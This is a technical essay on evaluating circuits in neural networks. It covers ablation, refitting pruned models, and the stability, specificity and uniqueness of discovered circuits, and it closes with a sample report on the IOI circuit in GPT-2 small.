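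For IOI, Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a closely matched prompt that has different names. The component ranking from optimal ablation correlated with the counterfactual ranking at 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This high correlation makes optimal ablation attractive for behaviours that have no natural matched prompt. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because a counterfactual output can still carry information about the original prompt.

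**The output layer.** The next step is to refit the weights that combine the retained outputs. If H holds the retained components' outputs on each training example and Y the targets, the weights with the lowest squared error are:

W = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀY

This is ordinary least squares, which finds the true minimum. If the refit fails on plenty of data, no linear combination of these outputs is sufficient.

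Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, used this kind of refit to find out how much pruning can remove from a network. They trained small "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons to imitate a random "teacher" network with 10. A student with more than 10 neurons has more than it needs, so the number of parameters that pruning has to keep should level off beyond that width. Without refitting, that number kept rising for all three pruning methods they tried: removing the smallest weights, removing weights with a small estimated effect on the student's output, and greedily removing whole neurons.

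When Matveev and colleagues recomputed the output layer after each removal, neuron pruning kept far fewer parameters. The number stopped growing with the student's width and approached the number that the same procedure kept in the teacher. The other two methods still kept noticeably more parameters in wider students. A wide student probably spreads the work of one teacher neuron over several of its own, like the two halves of x. Each of these neurons is then necessary if the remaining weights stay frozen, but fewer are enough if the output layer is refitted.

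The output layer contains about half the weights in these networks, so this refit can adjust many parameters. Matveev and colleagues didn't repeat it on their digit classifier, because the formula requires a squared-error loss. They also measured how many directions in parameter space are enough to recover the performance, where each direction is a combination of all the parameters. Even after refitting, all three pruning methods kept more parameters than the lowest number of directions that was enough. Some of the redundancy therefore seems to lie in combinations of parameters from different neurons, which removing whole components can't exploit.

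Fine-tuning all the retained weights lets every remaining component change what it computes. This is the most flexible refit and the hardest to interpret. Gradient descent may stop well short of the minimum, so the loss it reaches is an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss. If fine-tuning restores performance, the removed components weren't necessary for it, but if performance stays low, they may have been necessary or the optimisation may have failed.

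### How well pruned networks recover

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from research on pruning, which usually removes individual weights from the whole network. It therefore shows how much networks can compensate for missing parts, but is little help in judging whether a particular circuit was correctly identified.

Fine-tuning can make up for the loss of most of a network's connections. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed the weakest connections from small image classifiers in 5,000 steps, fine-tuning after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of performance. The fully connected network's performance collapsed when only about 1% were left. Without fine-tuning, performance fell quickly.

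The surviving weights barely moved for most of this process, and the large changes occurred near the collapse, mainly in the last layer. Moderate pruning therefore seems to require only small corrections at each step, while the final stages require the network to reorganise. However, the clearest comparison is between weights 100 pruning steps apart, so small corrections could still add up over thousands of steps.

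Pesce and colleagues also trained equally small networks from the original starting weights. A network with randomly selected connections couldn't learn the task. A rewired version of the pruned network, in which each neuron had the same number of connections but to different neurons, could learn it, although less well than the full model. The ability to learn thus depended heavily on how many connections each neuron had. A retained circuit's ability to learn a task is therefore weak evidence that its particular edges matter, unless rewired versions with the same number of connections per component learn it less well.

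Recovery can also leave a network more fragile. In *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Díaz-Faloh and Mulet (2025) trained a network with one visible and one hidden layer to generate images of digits. They removed its smallest weights until the images were visibly worse, retrained what was left, and compared the result with a network that had the same proportion of weights missing from the start.

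Retraining initially brought the quality back to nearly its original level. But when Díaz-Faloh and Mulet removed still more weights, the retrained networks failed sooner than those trained sparse from the start. The difference was small but appeared in every case they show. They attribute it to the inherited weights. As evidence, they report that new networks trained with the same weights missing, but with fresh starting values for the others, learned different interactions from the retrained ones. They don't report how well these new networks withstood further pruning, so the explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

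A failed refit does not necessarily mean that the removed components were needed. The remaining components may be able to support the behaviour, but refitting from their inherited weights may fail to recover it.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found a larger increase in fragility in a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same architecture as language models. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, fine-tuned the network, and then replaced the outputs of a random 10% of its nodes (individual activations, or a head's queries, keys or values) with their means.

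| Model | Accuracy it kept after the ablation |
|---|---|
| Original | 76% |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 74% |
| 70% of weights removed, then fine-tuned | 50–55% |
| 90% of weights removed, then fine-tuned | 1–2% |

The percentages are relative to each model's own accuracy. At 70%, the recovered models were within a few points of the original before this ablation, so their fragility didn't show in their accuracy. Fine-tuning alone had almost no effect, which suggests that the pruning caused the fragility. The ten-component example is similar. The damage from ablating c₁ is 0.01 in the original network, but 1 after the refit has kept only x and c₁.

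A component that is necessary in the refitted network may thus have been one of many in the original. The number of components a behaviour requires also depends on how the network was trained. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reports slightly larger circuits in the pruned and fine-tuned models than in the original, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that language models trained further to use sparse attention needed fewer heads and edges to account for 90% of a prediction. That training came before the circuit search, so the experiment doesn't test whether a circuit from the original model survives a refit.

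### Putting the original weights back

In another experiment, Zhang tested whether a circuit contains what a damaged network has lost. Zhang removed 70% of the vision transformer's weights and then, instead of fine-tuning the network, restored some of them to their original values. For each of 100 image classes, a learned mask had already identified a circuit in the original network, containing about 15% of the nodes on average. A weight belonged to the circuit if it connected two of the circuit's nodes.

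Restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit, only a few percent of the weights in the transformer's layers, undid 93% of the total damage to the classes' log-probabilities under one pruning method and 81% under another. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes undid at most 42%. Restoring weights from outside the circuit, in the same layers and with similar pruning scores, did no better. When Zhang matched the number of weights exactly in every layer and score range, restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of the damage under the first pruning method, compared with 8% for the matched weights.

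Pruning damaged the American alligator class the most, lowering the model's accuracy on it from 92% to 48%. Restoring the circuit for that class brought accuracy back to 92%.

The restored weights have their original values, so this recovery must come from something the network had already learned. This makes it better evidence about the original computation than a successful fine-tune. But the rest of the network still had 30% of its weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the circuit is sufficient on its own. The circuits also came from learned masks, and circuits found by attribution might do worse. When Zhang instead chose individual weights by their importance to the class, the best scoring method undid only about 65% of the damage.

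Some gradient-based choices also raised the class's log-probability by making the model predict that class for images of other things. In a test with only alligator images, this would have looked like a repair. The same could happen when refitting a language model's circuit if every training prompt has the same kind of answer.

### When several components would do

In the ten-component example, a refit of all 11 components has no unique solution, because any weights on the small components that add up to 10 cancel the noise. One refit could put a weight of 10 on c₁ and 0 on the other small components, and another could do the same with c₂. c₁ would look essential and c₂ useless in the first refit, and the reverse would be true in the second.

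Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this problem. They consider input features that carry overlapping information, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. Retraining the model with a different random seed can change which of the two it relies on. They show that a ranking can't have all three of these properties:

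- It agrees with the importance of the features in each trained model.
- It is the same for all the models.
- It puts every pair in order, with no ties.

The proof needs only two models that disagree about a pair. A ranking without ties must put one feature of the pair first. If the ranking is the same for both models, it puts that feature first in both, and is therefore wrong about one of them. (Caraker and colleagues call the three properties faithful, stable and complete, but these words mean something different when applied to circuits.)

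The theorem is about input features and retrained models, so applying it to components is an analogy. But the argument uses nothing specific to inputs, and it also applies if we compare several refits of the same components. It doesn't apply to a single frozen network, where each of the ten small components has an effect of exactly 0.01, so ranking them as tied is correct.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 trained models, which produces ties between interchangeable features. For a circuit, it would be more informative to report the group, which in the example would be "x and at least one of c₁ to c₁₀". The penalty used in the refit can hide such a group. A penalty on the size of the weights spreads the weight equally over all ten components, while a penalty on the number of components, as in learned masks, keeps only one.

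Real components are rarely exact copies of each other, so it matters how many remain. Suppose each small component also has independent noise with a variance of 0.001. After a refit, the error is 0.083 when x is kept with one small component, 0.045 with two, and 0.010 with all ten. With a single small component, the refit has to amplify its noise along with its signal, whereas the noise of several components averages out. It still makes no difference which small components are kept, but one is no longer enough to recover the original accuracy.

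### No direct test on a language-model circuit

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have taken a circuit found by attribution in a language model, removed everything else, jointly refitted the components that remain and compared the result with matched controls. The closest work prunes models for a whole task, such as summarising dialogues, which involves far more than a behaviour like IOI.

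*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) comes close to the first half of such a test. It scores the attention heads and MLPs of BERT, an older language model, by how sensitive the loss is to switching each one off. These scores are a form of attribution, since they come from a single backward pass. It then repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and the lowest-scoring MLP, as long as the model keeps over 90% of its performance. But the paper selects components for an entire language task and doesn't propose a mechanism that refitting could confirm or refute.

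*Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) compares frozen and adaptive pruning more directly. It ranks the heads of a summarisation model by importance, then masks heads either in the trained model or during fine-tuning. It concludes that the ranking is a useful guide in both cases. The ranking changed somewhat with the random seed and the learning rate, which is expected if some heads are interchangeable.

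Other results suggest that the two approaches can favour different heads. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reviews earlier work in which researchers disabled one head at a time and left the rest fixed. On most tasks, the most important head in each layer had no recognisable function. In work that trained the model to use only a few heads, most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function, such as attending to particular positions or to rare words. These findings come from separate studies, so something other than the refit may explain the difference.

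In IOI, removing the name movers does little damage even without a refit, so an otherwise complete model probably depends on them very little. They may matter much more in a small circuit that has no backup heads, and a test should check this. We also don't know whether the low-ranked heads outside the published circuit include something like c₁, and a refit is a good way to find out.

### A protocol for refitting a circuit

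1. **Fix the question in advance.** Choose the retained set, the replacement values for everything else, the loss, and the parameters that may change. If the aim is to reproduce the model, the loss should compare the circuit's output with the original model's output. Training on correct answers rewards the circuit for fixing the model's mistakes.

2. **Start with the smallest adjustment.** Measure the frozen circuit, then optimise the replacement constants, then the weights on the retained outputs, and only then fine-tune. If the loss recovers at an early step, there is less room for the components to have learned something new.

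3. **Refit the full model too.** In Zhang's experiments, fine-tuning on labels moved the predictions of the unpruned model about as far as those of the model with 70% of its weights missing. Without this control, one could easily blame the removal for changes that come from the fine-tuning.

4. **Refit control sets.** These should include the same random and score-matched sets as for a subset ablation. Another useful control is the circuit itself with fresh random weights. Every set should get the same data, the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate.

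5. **Test on held-out data.** For IOI, this means new names and new sentence templates. A least-squares refit can match its training prompts perfectly by chance if there are nearly as many retained outputs as prompts. It is also worth measuring the loss on ordinary text, in case the refit has made the model answer every prompt with a name.

6. **Drop and add components.** Remove each retained component in turn and refit to measure its need. Then add low-ranked components to the circuit, singly and in groups, and refit again. In the ten-component example, this is the step that reveals c₁.

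7. **Repeat with several random seeds.** If different seeds rely on different components, report them as a group of substitutes.

8. **Plot the loss against training steps.** Record how far the retained weights move as well. A single final number hides the difference between a quick adjustment and a long period of learning.

Using an equal number of steps can still bias the comparison against low-ranked components. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.25, the refit of x alone in the ten-component example reaches its minimum of 0.5 in one step. The refit of x and c₁ is much slower because c₁'s small output gives its weight a small gradient.

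| Training steps | Error, x alone | Error, x and c₁ | Apparent need for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.50 |

Stopping after one step would give a fifth of the true need. The curve for x and c₁ would still be falling at that point, a sign that the budget is too small. Least squares avoids the problem when it applies, and so does rescaling each component's output to a similar size before refitting.

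The shape of the curves also helps to interpret a recovery.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The circuit recovers quickly and the control sets slowly | It retained most of what the task requires |
| The circuit and the control sets recover equally fast | The refit can learn the task from almost any components |
| The circuit recovers no faster than a copy with fresh random weights | Its trained weights gave it no advantage |
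| The circuit levels off above the full model until one adds a low-ranked component | It lacked that component or a substitute |

### What a successful refit shows

A successful refit shows that the retained components can support the behaviour, but not that they produced it in the original model. In the ten-component example, c₁ cancels a tenth of the noise in the original network and all of it after even the simplest refit. The refit reveals that c₁ carries information about n in the original network. But someone who studied only the refitted network would conclude that x and c₁ alone produced the original behaviour, when nine other components had done most of the cancelling.

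With fine-tuning the gap can be much wider, because the remaining components may relearn the task. If one removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and fine-tuned the rest on IOI, other heads would probably learn to copy the name. The name movers would then hardly be needed after refitting, despite their role in the intact model. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* makes the related point that heads that change too much during fine-tuning can no longer be matched one-to-one with the original heads. A statement such as "head 9.9 is necessary after refitting" may then be about a head that shares little with the original except its position.

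One can test separately whether the refit preserved the original mechanism. If it did, the refitted name movers in IOI should still attend to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Corrupting the signal from the S-inhibition heads should still make the name movers attend to the wrong name. If the retained heads reach the right answer in some other way, the refit has produced a new circuit for the same task.

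## What a partial circuit entitles one to claim

Shi and colleagues examined four circuits from trained models, and each failed at least one of their strict tests. A partial circuit can still support useful claims, but different claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "These components suffice" | The circuit alone matches the full model on held-out prompts, and does better than random sets of the same size | Whether the intact model relies on these components, and whether they also suffice with other replacement values |
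| "These components are necessary" | Removing them from the intact model does more damage than removing matched sets | Whether they compute the behaviour or only carry something it needs |
| "The rest is irrelevant" | Ablating parts of the complement changes nothing, either in the intact model or after parts of the circuit are gone | Subsets and prompts that nobody tried, and what a refit would need |
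| "This is the mechanism" | Evidence for sufficiency and necessity, tests of what each component does, and comparisons with rival circuits | Other explanations that predict the same results |
| "Removing this removes the capability" | The behaviour stays absent with varied prompts and several kinds of ablation, after removing backups, and after refitting what remains | Longer retraining, and prompts that nobody tried |

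The claim about capability is the hardest to support because a capability is broader than any one metric. A model that no longer prefers "Mary" to "John" in 15 sentence templates may still track who gave what to whom in other sentences. The claim also needs a stated training budget, since a network can relearn many tasks with enough fine-tuning.

### From "enough" to "nothing else matters"

"The top-scoring components suffice, so the rest does not matter" is a common way to reason about circuits. It combines four assumptions:

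1. The scores put the important components at the top.
2. The top components suffice.
3. If they suffice, the model doesn't need anything else.
4. Anything the model doesn't need can be ignored.

A small example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose the metric is

M = 2 × max(a, b/2) + 0.8h − 0.8g

where each component is 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Component b is a weak backup for a, while h and g have opposite effects.

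| Components ablated | M |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| b, h and g | 2 |
| h | 1.2 |
| g | 2.8 |
| a | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |

**The scores can put some important components at the top and miss others.** Component a correctly ranks first because it has the largest single effect, 1, but the backup b scores 0. Rankings can also fail to produce a small working circuit, as in the fly network.

**The top components suffice.** A circuit containing only component a gives M = 2, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 100%. Real circuits rarely match the full model this well. A faithfulness of 87% leaves some of the behaviour unexplained, and the figure may change with a different replacement value.

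A circuit can be sufficient even if the model also relies on components outside it. A perfect sufficiency score shows that the complement's joint effect is 0, but parts of the complement can still have large effects. Ablating h alone lowers M by 40%, which the sufficiency test doesn't reveal because it also ablates g. Component b has no effect while a is present, but supplies everything that remains of M once a is ablated.

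**Whether one can ignore a component the model doesn't need depends on the purpose**, as with the IOI backups. One can ignore b when predicting M in the intact model, but not when trying to disable the behaviour. A low-scoring component may also become necessary when one refits a small circuit, as in the ten-component example.

The sufficiency test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, on the tested prompts, replacing everything outside the circuit at once with the chosen values leaves the average metric about the same.

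### Stability: would the same procedure find the circuit again?

Researchers select a circuit using a sample of prompts, so a different sample may produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary for this reason, using IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

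Their main test was the bootstrap. It draws prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some prompts then appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times, repeated the whole circuit search each time, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index:

J = (number of edges in both circuits) / (number of edges in either circuit)

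The tests also included paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same wider distribution. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

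With an index of 0.561, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the averages for paraphrasing leave out subject–verb agreement.

The attribution settings also affected which circuit was found. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants. One found a circuit of 10 edges and another a circuit of 28. The reported index of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three edges, yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19.

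On IOI, two configurations selected the same six edges, but their circuit errors were 0.69 and 0.82. The configurations used different replacement values, which presumably explains the difference.

These errors also limit what the study shows. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 69% of prompts fails the sufficiency test, and it isn't surprising that a search that finds such circuits is unstable. Several circuits also had fewer than ten edges, so changing one or two of them changes the index a lot.

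Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact single effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still be included in one sample of prompts and excluded from another. Suppose the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its average score. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 10% of that average. If the cutoff is 5% below the average, the edge will fall below it in about three samples out of ten. So a circuit can have a stable core while its less important edges keep changing. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it doesn't show whether the changes are in the core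 or in the less important edges.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. At 0.8, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 89 edges. This is a reasonable warning level, but a high index doesn't show that the circuit is right, because a method that makes the same mistake on every sample would score 1.

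### Specificity: is it a circuit for this task?

A circuit can pass a necessity test because it contains parts that nearly every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this on six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each task, the study took the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 examples as that example's circuit, then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these.

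The study zero-ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other examples of every task. For each task A, it calculated:

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

The table gives the average gap, along with the typical share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covered.

| Components | Attribution method | Share covered | Specificity gap |
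|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. For most tasks, removing the task's own circuit still did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type, which is a standard control. Passing this control therefore can't establish that a circuit is specific to its task.

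EAP-IG circuits for different tasks also overlapped heavily, with an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

The MLP blocks may explain much of the result. In the two Gemma models, they made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Zeroing many whole MLP blocks probably disrupts almost everything a model does, so accuracy would fall close to its minimum on every task, leaving little room for a gap. The conclusions also held with mean ablation, but a mean over many prompts erases most of what a block contributes too. The study therefore shows that removing these components isn't targeted, but not that the model adds numbers and answers science questions in the same way, because the tasks could use different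 neurons or edges of the same blocks.

For five of the six tasks, removing only the components that the task's circuit didn't share with another task's circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was a partial exception, because removing its unshared components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The gap can also make an indiscriminate circuit look specific. Suppose removing A's circuit lowers the score by 80 points on both A and B, while removing B's circuit lowers it by 10 points on A and 60 on B. Task A has a gap of 70, even though removing its circuit damages B just as much. The problem shows up in task B's gap, which is −20. A report should therefore give how much removing each circuit damages each task, as well as the gap for the task of interest.

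### Uniqueness: many circuits can pass the same test

Even a stable, specific circuit may be one of several that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

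When every circuit was run on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, 85 gave the right answer every time. Interpreting each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

There are so many interpretations because we have to choose which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It fits OR perfectly if we count any output above 0.5 as 1, but it fits AND just as well if we set the threshold at 1.5.

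The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn several functions (up to four) at once. This suggests that training a network on more tasks leaves fewer alternative explanations, though it is hard to extrapolate from logic gates to language models.

These numbers overstate the disagreement between circuits. The search counts every set of connections that works, so two circuits that differ by one idle connection count separately. It also tests only sufficiency. Removing the same parts from the full network and from each circuit would probably rule out many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit is a weaker solution because it can easily omit a backup. In their experiments,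 size alone also didn't identify a single explanation.

### When different circuits reflect one mechanism

Language models also have many different circuits that pass, but the differences between them may not mean much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a copying task in which the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the same five words again. The model should then repeat the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture. Running ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

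In Pythia 1.4B, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.385 when they came from the same band and 0.366 when they came from different bands. The circuits still retained most of the full model's accuracy, so circuits that pass the sufficiency test can also be unstable.

The edges that looked specific to one band were useful for all of them, although the slightly greater overlap within bands could suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently. The study tested this by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding those found for only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point.

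The edges common to all five conditions retained only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia 1.4B. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Interchangeable edges can produce this pattern, because each search may keep a different one. If so, reporting only the edges that every search finds would leave out something the behaviour depends on.

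A negative result like this is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. The study therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether a model had to copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling memorised answers depended on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

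"One mechanism" is still slightly too strong a claim. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. The study attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern didn't appear for subject–verb agreement, but the common-word circuits still can't fully replace the rare-word ones.

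The study also leaves open whether the model contains several parallel routes. Removing almost any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero, which suggests that any such routes share important parts. A completely separate second route should have preserved some accuracy.

Passing a sufficiency test didn't identify the algorithm in the toy networks, and a difference in edges didn't show a difference in function in the Pythia models. To claim that two circuits implement different mechanisms, one should test each circuit on the other's prompts. To claim that a circuit implements a particular algorithm, one should change the intermediate values the algorithm predicts and check that the output changes accordingly.

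### What a partial circuit is good for

A partial circuit can still predict the result of an intervention. For example, ablating the top 20 edges for animacy supports a causal claim about those edges, even though they can't do the task alone.

The neuron circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covered only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, but removing a task's circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits are therefore poor descriptions of how the model handles any one example, but good places to intervene on most of the tasks. On IOI, however, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

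Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to let us predict and control behaviour. They cite an earlier dispute over a method that locates variables in a network's activations. Critics showed that the method's interventions could work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied that the resulting explanations could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Both sides can be right, because an intervention that works through a dormant pathway supports a claim about control but not one about how the intact model produces its answer.

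Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, show how useful partial explanations can be. Each graph covers a single prompt and traces how learned features influence one another and the answer. The graphs are partial by design, with the model's attention patterns taken as given and error terms representing whatever the features fail to reproduce.

The researchers test a graph by intervening on the original model. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares this to switching off part of a mouse's brain to see whether the expected behaviour stops. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that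 the model uses an intermediate representation of the state on this prompt, even though much of the graph remains unexplained.

Anthropic's team found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't weaken the result for Dallas, which rests on its own intervention, but it means the published examples aren't a representative sample of what the method can explain. Anyone using such graphs should report how many prompts they tried and how many gave a usable explanation. Writing down the predicted result of each intervention beforehand would also help, because it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a graph afterwards.

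### Does a clear role for each neuron give a complete picture?

A dispute in October 2026 raised the same issue for individual neurons. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in an essay that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

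For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he separately counts the two directions in which each neuron can respond and calls them poles. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he makes a preliminary estimate that about 90% of the poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The newsletter thezvi cautions that the 90% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%.

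Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. He also objected that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does and still miss the rest. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan for world domination when it fires with a neuron for socks.

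Nanda's example is an interaction, and labelling neurons one at a time can miss interactions for the same reason that single ablations can. A correct label for the backup component b in the example above would describe what makes b respond, but not show that b matters only when a is missing.

In the extracts that thezvi quotes, Cammarata argues that each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about. If he is right, partial circuits are a poor place to start. The evidence so far is mostly about the roles of single neurons, and a technical companion paper was still to come when these reports appeared.

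### A model report

A short table can record most of what a reader needs to judge a circuit. The example below is for the IOI circuit and uses results from Wang and colleagues and from later tests.

A report on an automatically discovered circuit should also say how stable the circuit is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three independent searches, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that most of them select. It also recommends testing the selected edges rather than whole components. In Pythia 1.4B, keeping every outgoing edge of the core's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the core's accuracy by 85 points.

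| Item | Entry for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Claim | With every MLP layer on, these 26 heads reproduce most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the indirect object on the tested prompts |
| Scope | One model and 15 sentence templates. The metric is the logit difference between the two names, which averages 3.56 |
| Selection | A manual search backwards from the output, with no measurement of how the circuit changes when the search is repeated |
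| Ablation | The test replaces heads outside the circuit with their means over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Sufficiency | 87% of the average logit difference. Ablating edges at the specified positions instead gives a median well over 100% |
| Subsets tried | Ten random subsets, each group of heads with the same role, and ten greedy subsets. The largest gap between circuit and model was 3.09 |
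| Controls | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing random sets with the same number of edges. The tests described here don't include its effect on unrelated tasks |
| Refit | None |
| Known gaps | The documented backups account for only about half of the heads' compensation when the name movers are missing. About a fifth of the circuit's edges can go without reducing faithfulness. The circuit also fails systematically on some ordinary inputs, according to a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso |
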